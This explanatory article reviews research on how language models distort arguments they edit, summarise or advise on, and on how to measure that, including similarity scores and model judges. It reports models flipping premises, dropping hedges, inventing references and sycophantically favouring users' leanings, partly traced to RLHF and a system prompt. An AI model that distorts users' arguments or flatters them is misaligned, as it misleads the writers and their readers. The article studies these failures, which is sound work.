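# How language models distort arguments when they rewrite, summarise, advise and moderate discussion

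## What a language model can change in an argument

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People use them to correct essays, shorten reports, talk over decisions and, on some social networks, explain what a stranger meant by a post. Much of this material is argument, in which somebody makes a claim and gives reasons for it. A model can make an argument easier to follow, but it can also make the claim stronger or weaker, or change the reasons for it, and fluent prose makes these changes easy to miss. Researchers in computer science and economics have begun to measure how often this happens and how it affects the people who rely on the result.

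### The parts of an argument

Suppose a resident sends this to the local council:

> The council should probably keep the library open on Sundays, at least until the new branch opens. I work the other six days, so Sunday is the only day I can take my children. During last autumn's trial, more people came on Sundays than on Mondays. Sunday staff do cost more and the budget is tight, but families would lose more than the council would save.

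The claim is that the library should stay open on Sundays. The reasons are that working parents have no other day and that closing would cost families more than it saves. The evidence is what a councillor could check, which is the attendance count from the trial and, more weakly, the writer's own working week. Two qualifiers limit the claim. "Probably" shows how sure the writer is, and "at least until the new branch opens" limits how long the request lasts.

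The order of the points matters too. The writer concedes the cost and then answers it, so the letter ends on the writer's side. If the halves of the last sentence were swapped, the letter would end on the tight budget, and a councillor might think the writer was partly giving in. A text's stance is whether, and how strongly, it is for or against something. This letter's stance is fairly firmly in favour of Sunday opening, within limits.

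### Five ways to change it

Deleting "probably" and the clause about the new branch turns a cautious, temporary request into a permanent demand, though the letter still reads well. Dropping qualifiers like these can do real damage outside local politics. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that noted extra space behind a patient's breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible causes. A paraphrase by Qwen3, a small open model, attributed the space to the disease outright. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that nobody had diagnosed.

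Now change "families would lose more" to "families would lose less". With one word the writer is offering a reason against the writer's own claim, a reversed premise. This sounds too crude for a modern program, but it happens. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (an LLM is a large language model), gave three commercial models a set of student essays on self-driving cars, which the students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". In an edit meant only to fix grammar, a Claude Haiku model returned "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". The "perhaps" has gone, the premise has flipped, and the sentence now argues against itself. (The prompt also included an expert's comments on the draft, which may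 have invited some of the rewriting.)

A softened conclusion is harder to spot. No councillor would object to "Sunday opening deserves careful consideration", but it no longer contains a request. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was about 69% higher among people who let the chatbot write much of the text than among people who had no chatbot. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so part of the gap may be due to the kind of people who chose to use it heavily.

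Or the model might replace the point about the six-day week with "Studies link library access to children's literacy." This may be a better reason for Sunday opening, but it isn't the writer's own, and the writer won't be able to say which studies if somebody asks. In the same experiment, heavy chatbot users drew more on statistics and expert opinion in their essays, while people writing alone argued more from personal experience.

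Last, a model can remove the opponents' side of the case. If it cuts the sentence about staff costs, the letter gets crisper, but a councillor who knows the budget will assume that the writer never thought about the cost. One of the student essays set out four objections to self-driving cars before concluding in favour of the cars. GPT-5 mini's revision kept that conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is "imperfect".

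Abdulhai and colleagues chose these edits as illustrations, so the edits are evidence that such changes occur, but not of how often. Writers' satisfaction doesn't indicate how often either, because the heavy chatbot users were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote unaided, even though they said the essays were less creative and less in their own voice.

### On the page, in advice, in a group

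Whenever a model reworks a text by editing, drafting or summarising, there is an original, and anyone who suspects a change can compare the two. Doing that reliably across thousands of texts takes some care.

When a language model gives advice, there is no original text to compare with its output. Suppose the resident asks a chatbot whether to send the letter at all, and the reply lists four considerations in favour and one against. The reply may change how much weight the resident gives to each consideration, and therefore what the resident decides.

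A slant too small to matter in one letter may matter in a group discussion, where the same model can handle everyone's contributions. The council might ask a model to condense five hundred letters into a page, or to moderate the public meeting. On social networks, a model may mediate between people who never asked to talk to it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of LinkedIn, which for more than two years offered to improve users' posts with a language model, and X, where a button marked "Explain this post" calls up Grok.

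More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted about a million messages by topic and found that writing made up 24% of them by mid-2025. About two-thirds of the writing requests, or roughly one message in six overall, asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or summarise text that the user had supplied. The share is higher at work. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Counts, Chen and colleagues examined prompts to Microsoft's office assistant, M365 Copilot, from one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter asked it to edit text, while about 7% were for summarising, planning and meeting tasks combined.

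Estimates of how often people ask for advice depend on how advice is defined. Chatterji and colleagues put "practical guidance" at about 29% of messages, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares a global share of 28.8% with 14.7% in Australia. But the category includes tutoring, workout plans and how-to questions, few of which involve an argument. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do, and finds that these make up roughly 6% of a million conversations from March and April 2026. Figures for group discussion are scarcer. *Asking Grok* (2026) looks at people who call Grok into public threads on X, where its typical reply got 44 views, so most replies reached few people beyond the person who asked.

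### Distortion, help and influence

If a model fixes the resident's spelling and splits a long sentence, but leaves the claim, reasons, evidence and limits unchanged, it has helped. Distortion is a change to an argument's content or structure, or to the weight it gets, that its author or user did not ask for and would not endorse. Endorsement is hard to judge because people accept edits without reading them closely. Researchers therefore look for a baseline that shows what would have happened without the model. Abdulhai and colleagues used the students' own second drafts. Their ideal is text like the writer's own after time and effort.

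Influence is a separate effect. If the chatbot tells the resident that the new branch opens next week, and the resident then throws away the letter, the model has changed the resident's mind by giving a good reason.

A chatbot can favour the view a person already leans towards and still bring people who disagree closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how much money to share with another person, and asked which way they leaned before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who had started out on opposite sides ended up closer together than they did without a chat, by 0.22 standard deviations, and on tasks with a right answer their accuracy rose by 0.12. Measuring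 both the chatbot's skew and its effect on people required the transcripts as well as the decisions.

### How a model is made, and where distortion could enter

Training begins with prediction. The program processes an enormous quantity of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers until it gives good odds on the next word, given the words before it. (Strictly it predicts tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word.)

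A language model may pick up the habits of the genres in its training text. Science journalists tend to drop scientists' hedges, and a model might do the same whenever it restates a finding. Belem and colleagues raise this possibility, but their data suggest it is at most part of the explanation. Human-written news versions of the same findings expressed a different level of certainty from the original 23.9% of the time, against 44% to 75% for the models' versions. The comparison is loose, since the journalists had other aims and more context. But the models also shifted certainty in plain paraphrases, when they had not been asked for newspaper style.

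Two studies tested whether a model bends a text towards the position it gives when asked directly. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link for scientific claims. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate one (a correlation of 0.41) for posts on contested topics such as gun control and abortion, though not on every topic. On atheism, for example, the models' own statements were favourable but their edits leaned against it. Both results may be right, because the first concerns how sure a sentence sounds and the second concerns which side a post is on. Models from different companies also leaned largely the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest this is because their training data overlaps, which is plausible but untested.

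Two simpler explanations, chance and the limits of small models, fit the evidence poorly. Models normally pick each word with some randomness, but certainty shifts became more common when Belem and colleagues switched it off. Larger models also shifted certainty often. The largest Claude model in their test did better than the smallest when rewriting findings as news, but it still shifted certainty in 55.7% of cases, and the largest GPT model did no better than the smallest.

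After prediction comes a stage that turns the predictor into an assistant. Part of it usually works like this: people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second program (the reward model) learns to score answers the way those people would, and the language model then trains to get high scores. The name for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The worry is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user more than the case deserves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes it worse. In their idealised version, an answer's new probability is proportional to

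old probability × e^(β × score),

where β is the strength of the training. Say a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, agreeing answers score one point higher than correcting ones, and β is 1. Agreement then rises to about 54%. Give the extra point to the correcting answers instead and it falls to about 14%. So everything turns on which kind of answer the reward model favours.

Shapira and colleagues checked this with publicly available reward models and factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average than those that didn't. When the researchers chose the top-scoring answer from larger batches, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but we can still only guess why human raters would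 favour agreement. One possibility is that raters who write their own questions share the misconceptions in them.

It is much less clear whether preference training also explains distorted editing. Abdulhai and colleagues speculate that training models for general approval, without a way to learn what a particular writer meant, favours text that most readers find convincing, a sort of clickbait. Belem and colleagues note earlier work that found a bias towards confident wording after RLHF, but that work was on question answering. Neither team tested this explanation on rewriting.

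Instructions can also slant a model's output. Besides the user's request, a model usually receives a system prompt, text that the company running the service sends with every message and that users seldom see. X had published its template for "Explain this post", which contains four guidelines, and Tsirtsis and colleagues used it to have Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, half from each side. Grok's claims supported the post's own stance more often when the post was pro-life, by about 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed the guidelines one at a time. Without the one that asks for "challenging mainstream narratives", the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while removing any of the others did not significantly shrink it. The sample is small and another model judged the stance of each claim, but because only one guideline changed at a time, this is the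 most direct evidence for any proposed cause of slanted output.

The user's own messages may matter as well. Anthropic found sycophantic replies in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where the user did not. It argues that Claude's training for helpfulness and empathy makes neutrality harder under pressure, especially when Claude hears only one side of a quarrel. That may be right, but the same difference would appear if people push back most on subjects where Claude is already inclined to give way. Relationship advice, which has high rates of both pushback and sycophancy, looks like such a subject.

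## How to test whether a text still makes the same argument

A careful reader with both versions of the library letter could find a distortion in a few minutes, but for five hundred letters, someone has to decide in advance what counts as a change and leave most of the counting to software. Several of the usual measures barely change when a rewrite reverses the meaning of a sentence, so it matters a good deal which one a study used.

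### The procedure, step by step

Testing whether an argument has changed requires a baseline for comparison. For a paraphrase or a grammar check, the baseline is the original, since its argument should not change. A request to improve an essay is harder to test, because writers who improve their own essays change the argument too. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore compared the models' revisions with the students' own second drafts. Students and models worked from the same 86 first drafts and expert comments, from the ArgRewrite collection, so the second drafts show how much change the comments called for. If a model writes from a brief and there is no original, researchers can assign the position beforehand. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) told models to argue about statements such as "We should increase fuel tax" from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree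 strongly".

Next, list the original's claims, the reasons for them and the qualifiers on each, one to a line. It helps to do this before reading the new version, because its wording may influence what you look for. Then search the new text for every item on the list, and reread it for anything not on the list. Here is the result for the student essay on self-driving cars that Claude Haiku edited for grammar.

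| In the student's draft | In the edited version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The phase of slowly adding the cars "would cause lingering tension" | The phase would cause tension and "last until production costs are reduced" | A new claim about when the phase ends |
| "At this time" | "At this time" | None |
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | The reason points the other way |
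| "perhaps" | Missing | The writer sounds certain |
| America is not ready | Not ready "until we can implement them efficiently" | A condition on the conclusion |

Only "at this time" is unchanged. The two additions are easy to overlook beside the reversed premise, so the second pass through the new text matters.

Software can do some of this matching. Belem and colleagues had a model pair each claim in whole scientific abstracts and radiology reports with its counterpart in the new text, then compare how certain the two sounded. They checked the medical version on 160 rewrites with known changes, and they call the results initial evidence. A claim omitted from the new text has no counterpart to compare, so omissions need to be counted separately.

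The fourth step is to score the stance of both versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), because a rewrite can keep every claim and still change the stance. The shift is the new score minus the old. If the library letter scores 0.80 and a polished version scores 0.90, the shift is +0.10.

A single output is weak evidence, because a model seldom returns the same text when given the same request twice. Tsirtsis and colleagues collected five outputs for each of three wordings of the request, for a total of fifteen edits of every post. Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials.

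The last step is to look at all the shifts together. Shifts of +0.10, −0.10, +0.05 and −0.05 average out to zero. Four shifts of +0.05 are harder to spot one at a time, but they all go in the same direction, which is a directional bias. Fifteen edits of one post are not independent evidence, so Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that gives each post and each wording of the request its own offset and estimates the average shift that remains.

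Rewrites can be unfaithful even when their changes average out to zero. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, increases and decreases roughly balanced, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed how sure the claim sounded. A check should therefore report how often rewrites change a claim as well as the average direction of the changes.

### Counting words

The simplest measures ignore meaning and look at vocabulary. One of them, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the share of a text that each word takes up. Call the shares in the original p, those in the new text q, and the average of the two m. Then

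JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

Suppose the original consists of two words in equal amounts, and the rewrite keeps both but gives half its length to a third word. The shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and their average is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The first sum is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.375), or about 0.415. The second is 2 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.375) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.208. Half of each, added together, gives 0.31. The scale runs from 0, when both texts use the same words in the same proportions, to 1, when they have no word in common. (Some software reports the square root, which here would be 0.56.)

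The measure works well for showing how heavily a model rewrites. The divergence between drafts was mostly 0.2 to 0.3 when the students revised their own essays, but averaged 0.476 when Claude Haiku made a general revision from the same comments.

But the divergence takes no account of word order. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" have a divergence of exactly 0. The two versions of the student's passage happen to have a divergence of about 0.31 as well. Without the two added "until" clauses, it is about 0.11, which comes from the synonyms for "perks" and "cons" and from three missing words, one of them "perhaps", and not from the reversal.

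### Similarity scores

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. People often treat this score as a test of whether two texts mean the same thing.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) illustrates a problem with similarity scores, which is that a denial can score as a closer match than a small change in wording. A long sentence about grants contains the words "additional funding may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gives 0.98.

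This happens partly because people usually reverse a sentence by inserting or swapping a word, whereas a faithful rewrite may replace nearly all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful full rewrites about 0.06, where 1 would mean the same vocabulary. Without controlling for the size of the edit, the reversal moved the embedding less than the faithful rewrite did in all 180 cases. When the edits were matched for size, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. So embeddings do respond to reversals, but the effect of rewording can hide that response. A rule that accepts any rewrite above a certain similarity will tend to accept a one-word reversal and reject a faithful paraphrase.

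Changes in certainty are even harder to detect with similarity scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes rewriting 504 scientific papers so that some versions were more hedged and others more assertive. Similarity to the originals stayed near the maximum of 1. This suited the experiment, which needed the content to stay the same, but it means the scores would not have revealed dropped qualifiers.

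The student's passage combines both problems. *ALEE* (2026), a set of tests for embeddings, has a category called role swap, in which the words stay the same but "who did what to whom" changes. The reversed premise is a change of this kind that also uses synonyms. The edit keeps 27 of the draft's 32 words, so its similarity score is likely to be high, and the harmless-looking additions would lower the score as much as the reversal would.

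Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to look for a common direction of change, a task that suits them better. On a two-dimensional map, they drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were long and roughly parallel. The pattern held with other embedding models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one embedding model. The arrows don't show whether the essays changed in tone, vocabulary or argument, and reducing hundreds of numbers to two makes that harder to work out.

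### Stance scores

Embeddings can also measure stance if they have labelled examples. For each topic, Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged the embeddings of posts that people had labelled as in favour, and separately those labelled as against, then scored each new post by which average it was closer to. They combined the scores from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. This method classified about 87% of social media posts correctly, ranging from 82% on feminism to 92% on climate change.

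The resulting score is the classifier's confidence that a post is in favour, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the post is in favour. An edit that makes a muddled post clearer may raise the score even if the writer's view hasn't changed. However, the researchers also ran the models with a range of ideological viewpoints added to their instructions, and the measured shifts changed as expected. For example, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. Because the measure followed a known change, it deserves more trust than an untested one.

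Their main analysis leaves out edits that reversed the original's stance, on the grounds that few users would post them. Including them gave similar results. Anyone checking texts for distortion should still count these edits separately, because a reversed stance is the most serious distortion.

Stance scores also reveal little about the reasons for a position. The student's draft and the edited version both conclude that America is not ready, so both would probably be scored as "against", with a modest difference between them. A classifier that relies on the conclusion could miss the reversed premise.

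### Fifty-seven metrics at once

If each measure misses some changes, using many of them might help. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) uses 57, most of them grouped by linguistic level. Fourteen are lexical, such as word length and readability. Fifteen are syntactic and include counts of how often the model merged, split or deleted sentences. Twenty-two are semantic. Two are pragmatic: persuasiveness and coherence, which a language model scores from 1 to 5. The other four count the parts of the argument: major claims, claims, premises, and sentences that are none of these.

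Huber and Niklaus asked six open models to improve student essays, very short arguments in English and German, and the ArgRewrite drafts. Two of the models produced barely legible text, and most of the detailed results come from the largest, a version of Llama 3.1. The models shortened the longer texts and used longer words in them. In the first ArgRewrite drafts, the Llama model merged sentences about 5.5 times per essay and deleted one only about 0.3 times. Scores for persuasiveness and coherence rose in almost all cases. The two researchers also compared the versions themselves, without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only about 66% of the texts.

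Huber and Niklaus concluded that the texts do not change semantically, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues, using the same ArgRewrite essays, concluded that models alter the meaning substantially. Some of this disagreement may be real, since the models and instructions differed, but more of it probably comes from the word "semantic". The semantic metrics in CLEAR cover tone, fluency and coherence, and reversing a premise can leave all of these unchanged. Counting premises wouldn't detect the reversal either, because a reversed premise is still a premise. The count fell by nearly five per first draft. Huber and Niklaus suspect that the model merged premises into longer sentences, but dropping premises would also lower the count.

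Their most worrying finding came from reading a small sample of rewrites. Where a writer had cited references, the Llama model sometimes invented more, a serious change to an argument because it adds evidence that does not exist. Abdulhai and colleagues rely on distances, word statistics and chosen examples, so neither study is based on a claim-by-claim count.

### How far to trust a model judge

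A model judge is a language model that scores or classifies texts in place of people. Unlike a word count, it can detect a reversed premise, and it can process thousands of texts overnight. However, it may share the weaknesses of the models it checks.

Belem and colleagues took more care than most. They showed GPT-5.4 mini two versions of a sentence, without revealing which was the original, and asked which one stated the finding with more certainty. They then repeated the question with the order reversed and recorded a tie if the two answers conflicted. To validate the model as a judge, they collected answers on 240 pairs from 129 people. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. So the model was at least as good a judge as one randomly chosen person, though individuals' answers correlated only weakly with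 the average on this task.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results. It tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, using two kinds of edit. Harmless edits changed the format, word order or level of formality. The other edits made the claim broader or firmer, and counted only if at least two of three human readers agreed that they did. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that strengthened the claim. They did best when a quantifier was strengthened, such as "some" to "all" (44.5%), and worst when a hedge was removed (21.0%), the same kind of change that turned the student's "perhaps America is not ready" into a flat statement.

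Suppose a model rewrites a thousand sentences and drops a hedge from a hundred of them. At those average rates, a judge would flag 21 of the hundred and about 50 of the 900 sound ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms. The best of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of the real changes overall. Chen and colleagues did not test the largest models, which may do better. They also had the judges grade sentences and then compared the grades. The task may be easier when judges see both versions at once, as they did in the study by Belem and colleagues.

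Other studies suggest where judges are likely to slip:

- They can miss a reversal inside a mixed text. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) describes planting known errors in texts that two judges had already accepted. Garbled text and changed occupations got past both judges at most 10% of the time. The reversals that got through mostly changed one aspect of a mixed review and left its overall opinion alone, much as the student's edit reversed a reason and kept the conclusion.
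- They run separate questions together. In *DETECT* (2025), which concerns simplified German texts, human experts' scores for simplicity and for preserving meaning had a correlation of only 0.25. For model judges it was 0.82, as if a text that reads easily must also be faithful. Fluent distortion is exactly what such a judge would let through.
- They can find distortion that isn't there. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write arguments from an assigned position and then, in a separate call, read the position back. "Disagree" usually came back as "disagree strongly". When nine people read the arguments on one statement, "The use of AI should be abandoned", most did not find the "disagree" arguments any stronger than intended, so the fault lay in the reading. For "agree" the fault lay in the writing, because people read all 20 arguments as disagreeing.

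In that last experiment, GPT-5.4 matched the majority view of the human readers 47% of the time, and individual readers matched it 74% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the readers, because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority. The experiment also used only one statement, so it is a narrow test. Model judges also agree only weakly with people about the summaries of public opinion in the DeliberationBank dataset.

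Results are also more doubtful when the judging model comes from the same company as the writing model. Belem and colleagues used a GPT model to judge the rewrites, and a GPT model had the lowest average rate of changed certainty. An older, unrelated classifier ranked the three sizes of GPT model in the same order, which supports that ranking but doesn't settle comparisons between companies. Abdulhai and colleagues also used a judge from the same company, GPT-4o, to classify the stance of essays that people had written with help from GPT-4o mini.

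### When to ask people

Human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers compared scientific claims with rewrites and judged whether the meaning was the same. One found a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. They saw different sets of claims, which may explain some of this sevenfold gap, but hardly all of it. The people who judged certainty for Belem and colleagues had an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

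Readers seem to agree more when the question is narrower. Chen and colleagues asked their readers only whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, and any two readers agreed about 85% of the time on average. Agreement fell to 40% for edits that only elaborated, such as adding a description after a name, because one reader in three thought that this changed the claim. Such edits may have no right answer for a judge to match.

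For a single important text, such as a medical report or the library letter, the list of claims and a careful reader are enough, and a similarity score adds very little. For a large batch, a model judge can check the texts first, provided that somebody has planted known changes among them to measure how many it misses. People are most needed to check hedges, to notice changed reasons in an otherwise unchanged argument, and to make any comparison in which the judge and the writer are closely related models. Several people should rate each text in a sample that includes texts the judge passed, since most of the dropped hedges will be in those.

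## Editing or drafting a person's argument

The resident with the library letter could have a chatbot write the whole letter, or write it alone and ask a chatbot to tidy it. Abdulhai and colleagues studied both approaches, each with a human baseline. Their evidence is strong on vocabulary and tone but weaker on whether the arguments changed.

### Drafting with a chatbot

The 100 people who wrote about money and happiness were all native English speakers living in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write unaided. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, as they pleased through a chat window. Twelve of them refused to let it write any of the essay. Including those 12, 28 people generated less than 40% of their text by their own estimate, which the researchers checked against the chat logs. The other 27 were the heavy users.

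The 68.9% rise in neutral essays among the heavy users is a relative figure. For example, if 30 of every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 of every 100 heavy users' essays would be. The heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives. The 28 light users rated their own essays much as the people without a chatbot did, and their essays fell in much the same place on a map of embeddings.

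The study randomly assigned 55 people to have access to a language model and 45 to go without, but the published test compares only the heavy users with the 45, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness may be more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway.

We also don't know what the participants thought. The questionnaire they filled in beforehand covered their writing habits and their attitude to AI, but not their opinion on money. So when Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions", they go further than their data, although they may well be right. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to this question. One of the unaided essays argues that money brings happiness when it pays for food, housing and medicine, but not when people spend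 it to look rich. GPT-4o sorted the essays into for, against and neutral, and conditional answers must be the hardest to sort.

The statistical evidence is also modest. The paper gives the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance were at work, as 0.017 in one place and as below 0.036 in another. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers tested many other differences on the same small groups, and some of those would fall below it by luck.

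The line between light and heavy use is blurry too. One light user pasted in a draft that opened by asking whether the saying "Money can't buy happiness" was "truly factual", and asked the chatbot how to make the draft clearer. The finished essay opens with the chatbot's replacement, word for word. Another light user asked, "How does money lead to happiness?" and the chatbot listed seven ways. The user then wrote the sentences of an essay arguing that money can lead to happiness, but took most of its reasons from that list: basic needs, less stress, new experiences and freedom.

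### Editing a finished draft

Self-selection is not a problem in the editing study, because the researchers ran every edit themselves. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku each revised the 86 student essays on self-driving cars, with and without the expert's comments. When the models had only a general instruction to revise the essay, the gap between students and models was wide.

| What changed from the first draft | Students' own revision | Models' general revision |
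|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | Down 40% to 60% |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | Up 57% to 90% |
| Positive words | Typically under 5% | Up 37% to 54% |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% | Up 24% to 38% |
| Words linked with trust | Typically under 5% | Up 17% to 53% |

Losing pronouns can weaken an argument because a first-person sentence is often evidence. The library writer knows from experience that "I work the other six days" is true. If an edit changes this to "Many residents work six days a week", it becomes a claim about the town, and a councillor could fairly ask for the figures. The models' revisions also scored higher on a measure of "analytic" language, which increases with formal and impersonal phrasing, so such an edit may replace testimony with generalisation even when the conclusion doesn't change.

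The figures for emotional words are weaker evidence about the argument, because they come from a list of words with fixed emotional labels, which ignores which side a word is used to support. The paper's introduction also describes the increase as "roughly doubling", but the measured increases are all around 50% or less.

The wording of the five instructions matters. Abdulhai and colleagues describe one of them as asking for minimal edits that make only necessary corrections, and they stress that the essays still moved a long way. But the actual prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which doesn't limit the model to necessary corrections. With this prompt, Claude Haiku's vocabulary diverged from the student's by 0.570 on average, compared with 0.476 under the general instruction. The three models moved the essays by 0.23 to 0.31 units on the embedding map with this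 prompt, and by 0.20 to 0.38 when asked to expand them.

The grammar prompt ("Revise this essay for grammar") asked for a limited edit, and it limited the changes much better when the models weren't also given expert comments. On the same map, Gemini and GPT-5 mini then moved the essays by only about 0.04 and 0.05. Measured with a second embedding model, whose units differ, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without comments. With comments, the shift roughly tripled, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. An expert's advice to add evidence or sharpen a claim is hard to reconcile with an instruction to fix only the grammar, and the models seem to have followed some of both. The reversed premise in the Claude Haiku edit came from a prompt that combined the two.

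The finding that models change meaning even when people ask only for grammar edits holds only when the request also contains suggestions about content. Comments had the opposite effect in general revisions, reducing the rise in emotional language, perhaps because they gave the model something specific to do.

Abdulhai and colleagues don't report how many of the 86 essays ended with a different conclusion. All the essays are about self-driving cars, so the common drift towards favouring the technology might be specific to this topic. The three models were also the smaller, cheaper members of their families, and stronger ones have since appeared.

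### What readers conclude about the writer

A much larger experiment fills several of these gaps by recording each writer's position first, covering 100 political topics and using human readers instead of a model judge. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, list their reasons as bullet points and write a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, chosen at random, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing how each had been written.

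Writers changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own, and about half of those who did said it expressed their opinion better. But readers of the model's version rated the same people as more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also rated them as friendlier and less angry. The increase in confidence was largest for people who sounded unsure in their own words (18.3 points, compared with 2.6 for people who already sounded sure). The effects were in the same direction for all three models.

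On this evidence, a model makes a political opinion sound firmer, whereas the essays about money became more neutral. The most likely reason is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the model some statement of the writer's position, while participants in the other experiment could type in just the question. The reply to the light user quoted above began by calling the relationship between money and happiness "complex and multifaceted", and a writer who copies from that kind of answer will produce a neutral essay. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the topics also differ, but it fits both results.

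The firmer version can still be a distortion even though the writers approved it. Most of them said they wouldn't want AI to make their political stance seem more extreme, rating this 35 out of 100 for acceptability on average, compared with 81 for making them seem clearer. They probably couldn't see from the text itself that it made them seem more extreme. A further 8,798 readers trusted writers more when AI had helped them, and more distorted text persuaded them more, so a writer who wants to win the argument has little reason to give up the distortion.

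### Peer reviews

People might take more care when their professional judgement is at stake. To find out, Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR bans reviewers from generating their reviews with AI, but Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews as generated. The researchers selected papers that had one fully human review and one fully generated review, about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers.

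The generated reviews gave higher scores, but the paper is inconsistent about how much higher. The abstract puts the gap at a full point. The body gives averages of 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3, which it and the Abdulhai and colleagues project page both describe as 10%, although 0.3 is about 7% of 4.13. Reviewers choose from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 4 is a borderline rejection and 6 a borderline acceptance, so a gap of 0.3 is equivalent to 15 reviewers in 100 choosing one step higher. That could change the decision on a borderline paper but wouldn't get a weak one accepted.

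The strengths and weaknesses listed in human and generated reviews also differed. A model judge labelled up to three of each per review. It found complaints that a paper was unclear in about 14 of every 100 human reviews, against 6 of every 100 generated ones. Generated reviews more often included doubts about whether the results would generalise to other settings (18 against 11) or whether the method would work at a larger scale (7 against 3). Praise for novelty was almost equally common in both. Some of the more striking percentages describe comments that were rare in both kinds of review. The 136% rise in praise for reproducibility, for instance, is from about 2 reviews in 100 to about 4.

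Pairing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that generated reviews gave higher scores because they were of better papers, but the reviewers may still have differed. Someone who breaks the rules to save time may know less about the topic, or care less, and might have given a generous score and a generic list of faults without any help. The evidence is observational, so nobody knows what these reviewers would have written unaided, and some may never have formed a view for a model to distort. The detector is also more likely to misclassify a human review as generated if its style is bland and fluent, and the researchers note that the tool could introduce correlations of this sort.

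### A high similarity score and a changed argument

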